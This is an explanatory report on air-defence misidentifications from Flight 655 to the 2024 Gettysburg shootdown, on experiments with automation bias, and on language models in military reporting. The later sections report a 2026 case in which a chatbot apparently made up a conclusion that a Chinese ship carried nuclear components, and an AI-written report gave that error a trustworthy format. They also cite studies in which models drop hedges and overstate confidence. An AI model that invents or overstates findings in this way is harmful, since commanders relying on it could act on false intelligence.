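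*APL's Contributions to Aegis Programs* (Wilkinson, 2001) describes a series of experiments at sea to improve the large screen displays on Aegis ships. Engineers from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Navy's technical adviser on Aegis, tried colour and better graphics, added commercial air corridors and territorial boundaries to the displays, and simplified the controls. The Navy based its second generation of large screen displays on this work and had installed them on Aegis cruisers and destroyers by 2001.

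The shootdown can be only part of the reason for this work, because the experiments began in 1987, the year before. Wilkinson does not mention Flight 655, the TADMUS display or an indicator of climb and descent. A map showing the corridors and boundaries would have been useful on 3 July, but it would not have been enough to identify the aircraft, because an attacker might also fly in an air corridor, as Crowe had argued.

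Designers kept trying to solve the problems Crowe had raised. Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues compared flat maps with a three-dimensional view containing realistic aircraft symbols, and found that the three-dimensional view did not help operators estimate altitude. McFarlane and Berger, in *The HSI Implications of a New Naval Combat System Alerting Technology*, tested a new way of handling the many alerts that Aegis sends its operators. Several changes, including moving less important alerts to another part of the screen, helped people deal with more of the critical ones.

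The displays have also had more basic faults. In 2025 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported continuing concerns about unreliable hardware and unstable software in the Aegis Display System and the SPY-1 radar. By then the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, had shot down an American fighter.

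## Later air-defence shootdowns, 2003 to 2024

The Gettysburg shootdown was at least the fourth since 2003 in which a crew with modern air-defence equipment fired on an aircraft it should have left alone. Relying more on its computers might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, which misreported correct data, but in the earliest of the later cases the crew believed a computer that was wrong.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

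Before dawn on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. A nearby US Army battery of Patriot surface-to-air missiles was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, coming directly at the crew. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired. Their missile hit the second Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after its pilot had begun his descent, and killed both men aboard.

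The Patriot's computer classified targets by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began descending towards its base. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer who studied this case and the Gettysburg's in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, writes that nobody expected such missiles in the area.

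The computer's criteria already included the lack of an IFF reply, so when the crew got no answer to their query, the result seemed to confirm the classification but added little new evidence.

The Tornado did not respond because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that gave no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the transponder's encrypted mode before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The battery could also have queried the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have responded in Mode 1 either, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

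The crew had few other ways to find out what the aircraft was. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew could have waited, however, and the board found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it trained them on generic threats instead of false alarms. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who thought too much happened at once in the practice battles, so that "all it trains you to do is just react".

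Both official accounts accepted that the crew had followed their rules. A US Central Command report, quoted by FlightGlobal, called the shot "perceived self-defence, in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The British board listed those rules among the contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the training, the missing communications and how planners had routed returning aircraft. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin focused more on the crew, according to The Register (2004), describing "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The board called the same crew fully trained. Both descriptions can be true, since the crew's training had taught them to rely on the technology.

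On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Patriot system had classified his jet as a ballistic missile, and the soldiers again accepted the classification. This second shootdown makes it hard to blame the first on one inexperienced crew or one broken transponder.

### Flight 752

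On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards, whose gunboats had fought the Vincennes, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence crews expected a counterattack. The authorities had not closed the airspace. The Boeing 737 took off at 6:12, almost an hour late.

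Iran denied responsibility for three days. Then Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that a missile unit's operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization gave a fuller account in its final report of March 2021. The unit's crew had moved their vehicle and not realigned its radar properly, so every bearing on the display was off by about 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's international airport therefore appeared to be approaching from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the permission his orders required. According to the report, he launched the first missile about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft and another about half a minute later.

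The radar's misalignment only partly explains the misidentification. A 107-degree error changes every target's compass bearing, but not its range, speed or rate of climb, or whether it is approaching the radar. The error could have kept the operator from connecting the track with the airport and so recognising an ordinary departure, but it could not have made a climbing airliner look like a cruise missile in any other respect.

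Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens and residents, and Ukraine rejected the report as incomplete. They objected that Iran had offered little evidence for the misalignment and had not properly explained why airliners were still flying. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, accused Iran of trying to hide the true causes. A Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. But it blamed the recklessness and incompetence of Iran's civil and military authorities, and did not accept that one operator's mistakes were enough to explain the shootdown.

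Iran was investigating its own armed forces, as the United States had done in 1988. The Vincennes's tapes let outsiders compare what the crew reported with what the equipment recorded. Without comparable data from the missile unit, nobody outside Iran can confirm what the operator's display showed. Flight 752 is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to faulty machines, but better evidence about the danger of leaving an airport open beside missile crews who expect an attack.

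### The Gettysburg

The Gettysburg was a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes but had much newer equipment. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described the ship's upgraded Aegis system as one of the most modern in service, and found the shootdown "all the more puzzling" for that reason. In December 2024 the ship was the air defence commander for the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The group was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen.

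On the evening of 21 December (GMT), the Truman launched its first strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. The group then reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to defend the ships. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to voice concern.

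By 21:51, in Shukla's timeline, the strike aircraft were back on the carrier. A few defensive fighters, the tankers that refuelled them and a radar plane were still flying, but observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. At 23:23 the cruiser detected two incoming tracks, which were two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornets returning from a refuelling mission. The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At 23:24 the ship announced that it was engaging them, and fired. Air Force Times puts the two launches between 23:25 and 23:26.

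The leading jet was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier for landing. Its crew watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it changed course towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. About 40 seconds after the first launch, the cruiser fired at the other jet, five miles behind. The pilot switched on his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind him. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

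### A missing reply on the Gettysburg

Each Super Hornet should have identified itself automatically in at least two ways. It could answer queries in Mode 5, the encrypted IFF reply that succeeded Mode IV, and broadcast its position and identity over Link 16, a newer data link than the Vincennes's Link 11. A separate network, Cooperative Engagement Capability, let the ships and the radar plane pool their sensor data. Shukla writes that the Gettysburg had known problems with all three.

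In the week before the shootdown, the watch officers logged an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day. They logged five more in the last five hours and did not report them to the strike group. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators who took over at the watch change did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning, so they saw the jets as unknown contacts, with no indication on the display of the reason.

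Other problems coincided with the change of watch. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which reduced the coverage of its main radar, and that the radar plane's radar had a fault. This is closer to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity than most of what went wrong on the Vincennes. Landing a helicopter has no obvious connection with identifying a jet, but it reduced radar coverage just when the crew needed it to make up for the missing replies.

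How heavily the crew should have weighed the jets' silence depended on whether the ship's equipment was working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy missile never answers a query and a friendly jet fails to answer 1% of the time. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, and is strong evidence of an attack. If the ship's faulty equipment loses half of all friendly replies, silence is only twice as likely from a missile, and is weak evidence. The display looks the same in both cases, so the operators needed to know about the fault to read it correctly, but the previous watch had not told them.

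Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described further missed chances in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its investigation. He wrote that one operator did receive a Mode 5 reply from the jet, but that when the track reappeared after the helicopter landed, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not persist.

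If Eyer is right, these warnings failed much as the call of "possible COMAIR" had in 1988, because someone had the correct answer but did not get it across. He relied on unnamed sources, though, and the Navy redacted its report so heavily that outsiders can check few of these details. There is better support for his claim that the Navy had delivered software to the ship with undisclosed faults that delayed IFF replies and Link 16 messages. After the report came out, a Navy official told The War Zone that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and had affected other ships (*How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*).

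### What the Navy's investigators concluded

The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent it. This judgment is much harsher than Rear Admiral Fogarty's of Rogers, although Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft coming from a hostile airfield, while Hodges's targets were landing on his own side's carrier.

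The investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Like other crews, the Gettysburg's operators ignored correct data, since they had good information elsewhere that the jets were friendly. But they also trusted a display that was missing the most important piece, the friendly label. Because they believed the IFF system and Link 16 were working, they took the missing label to mean that the jets weren't friendly, and the operators themselves then identified the jets as missiles.

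The crew knew little about the carrier's plans, which made that mistake easier. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Nobody from the cruiser helped plan the strikes, and Shukla reports that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defensive fighters. The job was also split, with the Gettysburg commanding the defence against missiles and an officer on the Truman controlling the fighters.

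The strike group used command by negation, as Rogers had inside his ship, so the cruiser could fire unless someone on the carrier stopped it. During the engagement a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The investigators thought the strike group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the trailing jet. The launches were 40 seconds apart, so he would have had to recognize the mistake very quickly, and command by negation works badly when a superior has too little time to object.

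The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown. That claim is hard to reconcile with the spending or with the ship's IFF record. Hodges left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times writes that his standard two-year tour ended.

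### Trusting wrong data and overriding correct data

The table sets the three later cases with enough detail beside the Vincennes.

| Aircraft | What the equipment showed | What the crew did | Time to decide | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Correct data: a climbing aircraft sending Mode III | Called it an F-14 and reported a descent | 3 min 40 s from first learning of a possible threat | Captain acted prudently on what he was told |
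| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong classification: an anti-radiation missile | Accepted it after an unanswered IFF query | About 1 min | Crew followed the rules; criteria, rules, training and IFF faults contributed |
| Flight 752, 2020 | By Iran's account, bearings wrong by about 107 degrees | Judged it hostile and fired without permission | 10 s in Iran's first account, about 45 s in its last | Misalignment and an unauthorised launch; Canada and Ukraine called the account incomplete |
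| Super Hornet, 2024 | Incomplete data: an unknown contact | Took it for a cruise missile | Roughly 1 to 3 min from detection | Decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and preventable at several levels |

All four aircraft were taking off or coming in to land. These are routine stages of a flight, but they involve changing height and flying past the defences around an airfield or carrier. All four air-defence crews were in a battle or expected an attack. Each time, other people knew what the aircraft was. Controllers were handling both airliners, the first Super Hornet had checked in with the carrier, and the Tornado was following a published return route. A working connection to those people would have helped the crews more than better sensors.

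To correct their error, the Patriot crew needed to doubt their computer, while the Vincennes crew needed to believe theirs, or at least to look at it again. Training every crew to be more sceptical of its equipment might have saved the Tornado, but it would have encouraged the mistake that destroyed Flight 655. Training crews to trust their equipment more would have had the opposite effects.

These cases are a problem for the common proposal to keep a human in the decision, because a human made the decision in all four. The Patriot crew was there to catch the computer's mistakes but had almost no means of doing so, and on the Vincennes the crew introduced the mistake.

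An operator improves on a computer only if he prevents more errors than he introduces by overriding it when it is right. When the computer is usually correct, even rare wrong overrides can outnumber the errors he prevents. Suppose a computer misidentifies one target in 1,000 and the operator catches half of those mistakes, preventing one error in every 2,000 targets. If he also wrongly overrides more than about one in 2,000 of the correct identifications, the crew would make fewer mistakes without him. These numbers are invented, and the real rates cannot be estimated from four shootdowns because nobody counts the times an operator gets it right.

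One possible answer is to let a crew fire only when the computer and the operator separately identify a target as hostile. This rule would have stopped the Vincennes, because Aegis had only established a track and people had supplied the enemy label. It would probably have stopped the Gettysburg too. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer and the crew agreed. It would also make a ship slower to defend itself against a real missile that its equipment failed to classify. Eyer writes that under the attack warning in force on the night the Gettysburg fired, the strike group's ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The loss of 37 sailors on the Stark shows why commanders give such orders.

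Aegis already contained a narrower version of this safeguard. According to Eyer, the Gettysburg's missile system automatically queried a target before any launch and would not fire if it received a valid Mode 5 reply. This check could block a launch the crew had ordered, but it depended on the same faulty replies that had misled the crew.

A human check is most useful when it draws on information the computer has not already used. For the Patriot crew, that would have been a voice line to someone who knew which aircraft were returning, and on the Gettysburg, a call to the carrier's approach controllers. On the Vincennes, a second man could have read the altitude for himself. Without such a source, an operator under time pressure can do little more than accept what the display shows or guess that it is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept it automation bias, and the effect is strong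 enough to measure in experiments.

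## Experiments on acting on machine advice and machine summaries

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it as letting automation replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". It can cause errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when they fired at the Tornado, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because no alarm went off. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a civilian example from Britain, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran post offices, as officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong.

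The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This may help explain the Patriot crews' trust in 2003, since *AI Safety and Automation Bias* lists the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War among its causes.

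### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

Earlier experiments mostly used small American samples and rarely dealt with military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.

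Each participant played five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and the last five rounds were harder. After the participant answered, an adviser gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants received no advice in about one round in nine.

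Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The top of that curve depends on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

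A changed answer is also a poor measure of bias, because it may be a change from wrong to right. During practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Better support for Horowitz and Kahn's theory comes from the people who did badly during practice. Among them, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

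### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

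To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
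| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The fourth row gives estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice accuracy. The gap remained statistically significant in this model, and none of the other factors was significant.

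The cadets' greater skill still makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser is right 65% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. When the two disagree, a participant who is right 77% of the time should keep the first answer, which has a 64% chance of being correct. For a participant who is right 52% of the time, the first answer has only a 37% chance of being correct, so it makes sense to switch. The public may therefore have followed wrong advice more often partly because they had less reason to trust themselves. The model adjusts for this only roughly, because its measure of each person's skill is based on five practice rounds.

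The result for rejected advice is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. But these counts are close to the expected number of rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which would produce about 519 rounds. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds.

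The counts therefore seem to include participants who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change because the advice agreed with them. If so, the 44% and 45% greatly overstate algorithm aversion and are poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

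The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random in both cases, so the description did not predict its accuracy. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the experiment could not show whether they would notice a highly recommended system performing badly, as the Patriot crews had needed to do.

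The study also does not show that West Point's training made the difference, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it did. The academy selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets all attended an American academy and 72% were men, while the comparison group came from nine countries and 43% were men. Kahn and colleagues did not test errors of omission, and they suggest repeating the work with experienced officers and enlisted personnel.

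Each participant in these experiments made a first judgment alone, with the evidence on the screen, before receiving advice. This probably made bad advice easier to resist than it would be in a CIC. On the Vincennes, people heard one another's opinions before they had settled on their own.

### What Aegis identified

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. Their source, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also states that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft. An article published by the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, makes the opposite mistake, blaming Aegis for identifying the airliner as a fighter and the crew for trusting the system too much.

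The Department of Defense inquiry supports neither version. Aegis had data showing a steady climb and a Mode III reply, both consistent with an airliner, but it did not identify the aircraft as one. People assigned the two key labels, "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14".

The table of Aegis functions in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* supports the same conclusion. It lists manual identification, in which an operator evaluates a track and assigns its identity. It also lists an automatic mode, but the example identities for that mode are friend, unknown and hostile, and an aircraft labelled "unknown" could be an airliner or a fighter.

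The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion because the crew had no machine advice to reject. By General Crist's account, GW never checked the altitude on his read-out, so he did not decide that it was wrong. Most of the crew's mistakes do not fit automation bias either. The closest is the identification supervisor's acceptance of the Mode II code, but he, not his control box, connected the code with Flight 655.

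*AI Safety and Automation Bias* also argues that the Navy had trained its Aegis crews to prefer human judgment to the system's. Part of its evidence is a 1991 training manual, but that dates from three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned. GW's trust in his colleagues doesn't show such a preference either, because a person can trust colleagues without distrusting computers.

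The correction matters because the mistaken versions imply that the remedy is to trust Aegis either more or less, and neither would have done much to make GW look at his read-out.

### What happens to doubt in a machine summary

Participants in the aircraft experiments could compare the advice with the picture, but an officer who reads a summary may see only what the summary includes. This matters more now that companies offer militaries large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that suppliers advertise these models for writing concise briefings and draft reports. They also record the common objection that AI systems that support decisions may make automation bias worse.

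One risk of summarising is losing hedges, words such as "possibly" or "I think" that make a statement less certain. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) measured this in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, counting conversational hedges separately from formal ones. Summarising tended to remove the conversational hedges. Formal hedges became relatively more prominent, but any increase in them was smaller than the loss of conversational ones. In one set-up, which also gave the model retrieved reference material, conversational hedges and total hedges both fell significantly, while formal hedges did not change significantly.

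Dropping hedges is not always a fault. People often say "I think" out of habit or politeness, and a good editor would often cut it. Medical videos are also very different from naval reports, and the size of the effect depended on how the researchers arranged the input. But the doubts expressed on the Vincennes were conversational too. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" expressed his uncertainty only through the word "possible". A summary that left out that word would claim too much, and one that left out the whole remark would deprive the captain of the only suggestion in the room that the aircraft was an airliner.

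*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes several other studies of how language models express uncertainty:

- Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to give helpful, decisive answers at the expense of expressing uncertainty, and hedged little.
- Eikema and colleagues (2025) found that models used hedging words inconsistently, but that further training improved the match between the words and the uncertainty.
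- Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were.
- Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user's words were anxious.

The 94% comes from models several generations old, so it is a poor guide to current ones. The last finding is the most worrying for a warship, where the situation is severe and the people asking are often anxious. It also shows that a user's wording can affect the answer. An officer who asks how fast the F-14 is descending might get a different account from one who asks whether its altitude is rising or falling. However, Jackson and colleagues' result concerns tone and does not establish this.

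Language models can also invent details. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a reference to a nonexistent article, credited to a real author or journal. In 2022, Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors. Invented details are hard to notice because they look as precise as real ones. A reader without the original data cannot tell whether an altitude of 7,800 feet or one of 12,000 feet is right.

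These studies examined the text that models produce and did not test how readers use a summary when they have only seconds to decide. The aircraft experiments had a time limit, but the advice was a single identification, friendly or enemy, not a summary.

### Two summaries of one minute

A summary can preserve or remove details such as those Aegis recorded at 10:23 (0653Z), the last full minute before Captain Rogers turned the firing key. Late in that minute, Aegis recorded Flight 655 at 14 nautical miles, 12,000 feet and 382 knots, still climbing. At about the same time, the tactical information coordinator began to report a descent.

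Both of the following summaries are illustrations written for this example, and no system produced them in 1988 or later.

A summary that kept the conflicting evidence might read, "Track 4131 is 14 miles away and closing at 382 knots. Radar shows it climbing through 12,000 feet, but the crew report a descent. The F-14 label is based largely on a Mode II reply that the computers never recorded."

**Illustration with the conflicts removed:** "An Iranian F-14 is 14 miles away, descending towards the ship at 382 knots and ignoring warnings."

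The second summary correctly states the aircraft's distance and speed, that it was approaching, and that nobody aboard had answered the warnings. It is wrong about the aircraft's type and the descent, and these errors are the hardest parts to question because nothing in the sentence shows where they came from.

| What the captain might ask | After the summary with the conflicts kept | After the summary with the conflicts removed |
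|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft descending? | He can have someone read the altitude twice and compare it with 12,000 feet | He has no altitude to compare and no sign of a disagreement |
| Is it an F-14? | He can ask whether anyone has seen the Mode II reply again | The identification appears settled |
| Could it be an airliner? | The climb and the doubtful label leave this open | He would have to think of it himself |

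With the first summary, Rogers would have known which facts were in dispute and that one of them was easy to check. He still would not have known that the aircraft was an airliner, and he might have fired anyway.

The second summary might not be a fault in the model. If the model had received only the crew's spoken reports, a sentence about a descending F-14 would summarize them accurately. A model that also had the radar data would have to report that the two disagreed or choose one of them. An instruction to give the captain one clear picture would encourage it to choose, and the result could resemble scenario fulfillment without stress or fatigue as the cause.

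However, a summary that keeps every conflict takes longer to read. At 150 words a minute, the fuller summary takes about 16 seconds to read aloud and the misleading one about 7. At 382 knots, the aircraft needed about 24 seconds to close from 14 miles to 11.5 miles, the range at which Rogers turned the key. The fuller summary would have left him about 8 seconds to check anything, and the misleading one about 17.

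A third illustration, "Closing at 14 miles: climbing on radar, descending by voice report; check altitude", takes about 5 seconds. It leaves out the doubt about the F-14 label, so the system's designer has to decide in advance that altitude matters more. That would have been a good choice for this minute, because a second look at the read-out could have settled the altitude question before the aircraft reached 12 miles.

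## Language-model reports in US military operations in 2026

In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led US forces to board the ship. The United States had attacked Iran in February and was still at war when an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders started planning to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

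The news reports relied on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage that distinguishes their accounts. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. The headline phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" both came from one person.

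The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had not answered AFP when The Straits Times published the agency's story, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or where it was going, so the claim that the report was false also depends on the anonymous sources.

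### How the error got into the report

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which directs the US military's special forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

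CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The classified material suggests it ran on a government network, since pasting intercepts into a public chatbot would have been a serious security breach. Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, reports that a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools mostly copy commercial products with few changes. If so, it may matter less which kind the analyst used.

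No published account of the ship report names the model. Fortune (2026) reported in March that until recently Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, had been the only model the Pentagon allowed in classified settings. This implies that others had been allowed by then, so the model may not have been Claude.

The accounts also don't explain what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the chatbot made up its conclusion, which is what people usually mean by a hallucination. It could also have misread an ambiguous entry on the manifest, or repeated a false claim from a public website. The difference matters for prevention because a reader could catch an invention by looking for its source and finding none, but a false claim from a website would have a source, and the reader would have to judge whether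 to believe it.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers could once infer something about the work behind a report from such a format, because an analyst writing it by hand also had to go back through the evidence.

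Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 draft findings are false, and that writing the reports by hand leads analysts to notice and drop 8 of those 10. Of the 92 reports that go out, 2 are false, or about 2%. If a language model writes the reports and analysts notice none of the errors, all 100 go out and 10% are false. The reports look the same in both cases, so commanders who learned to trust the format when analysts wrote the reports would keep trusting it when a model writes them.

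### How far it went and who stopped it

Lillis and Cohen write that the report circulated across the US military. It went from a special operations analyst to at least the people planning an interception in the Middle East, but nobody has said publicly which offices received it or whether any of them questioned it.

Officials caught the error shortly before the operation was due to begin, when they examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used a chatbot. The Chinese ship continued its voyage. CNN's sources did not identify the officials or explain why they looked more closely. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the discovery to a special operations analyst, but this seems to be a misreading of CNN's sentence, in which the analyst wrote the report.

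The time available to check for the error is also unknown. The military had launched aircraft and readied a boarding team, which suggests at least hours and perhaps days. The error therefore remained uncorrected for most of that time.

CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. Several said younger analysts tend to rely on the tools uncritically, and one said, "AI gets you to a bad idea faster". These are impressions, and without a count of AI-assisted reports and the errors in them, nobody can tell whether analysts who use chatbots make more mistakes than those who don't.

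Within days Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. They described a "potential AI-hallucination", which was more cautious than the headlines. The material they released did not independently establish that the failure had happened, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators wanted standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of the intelligence that agencies distribute, which no agency has managed for human errors.

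### What Maven did in the war

The senators' letter also raised the use of AI in choosing targets. The main system for this is the Maven Smart System, made by the software contractor Palantir. Maven is a decision support system, so it gives information to the people who decide and does not fire weapons itself. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a former naval intelligence officer, Maven's own algorithms pick out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence. Claude, which is built into Maven, then helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities.

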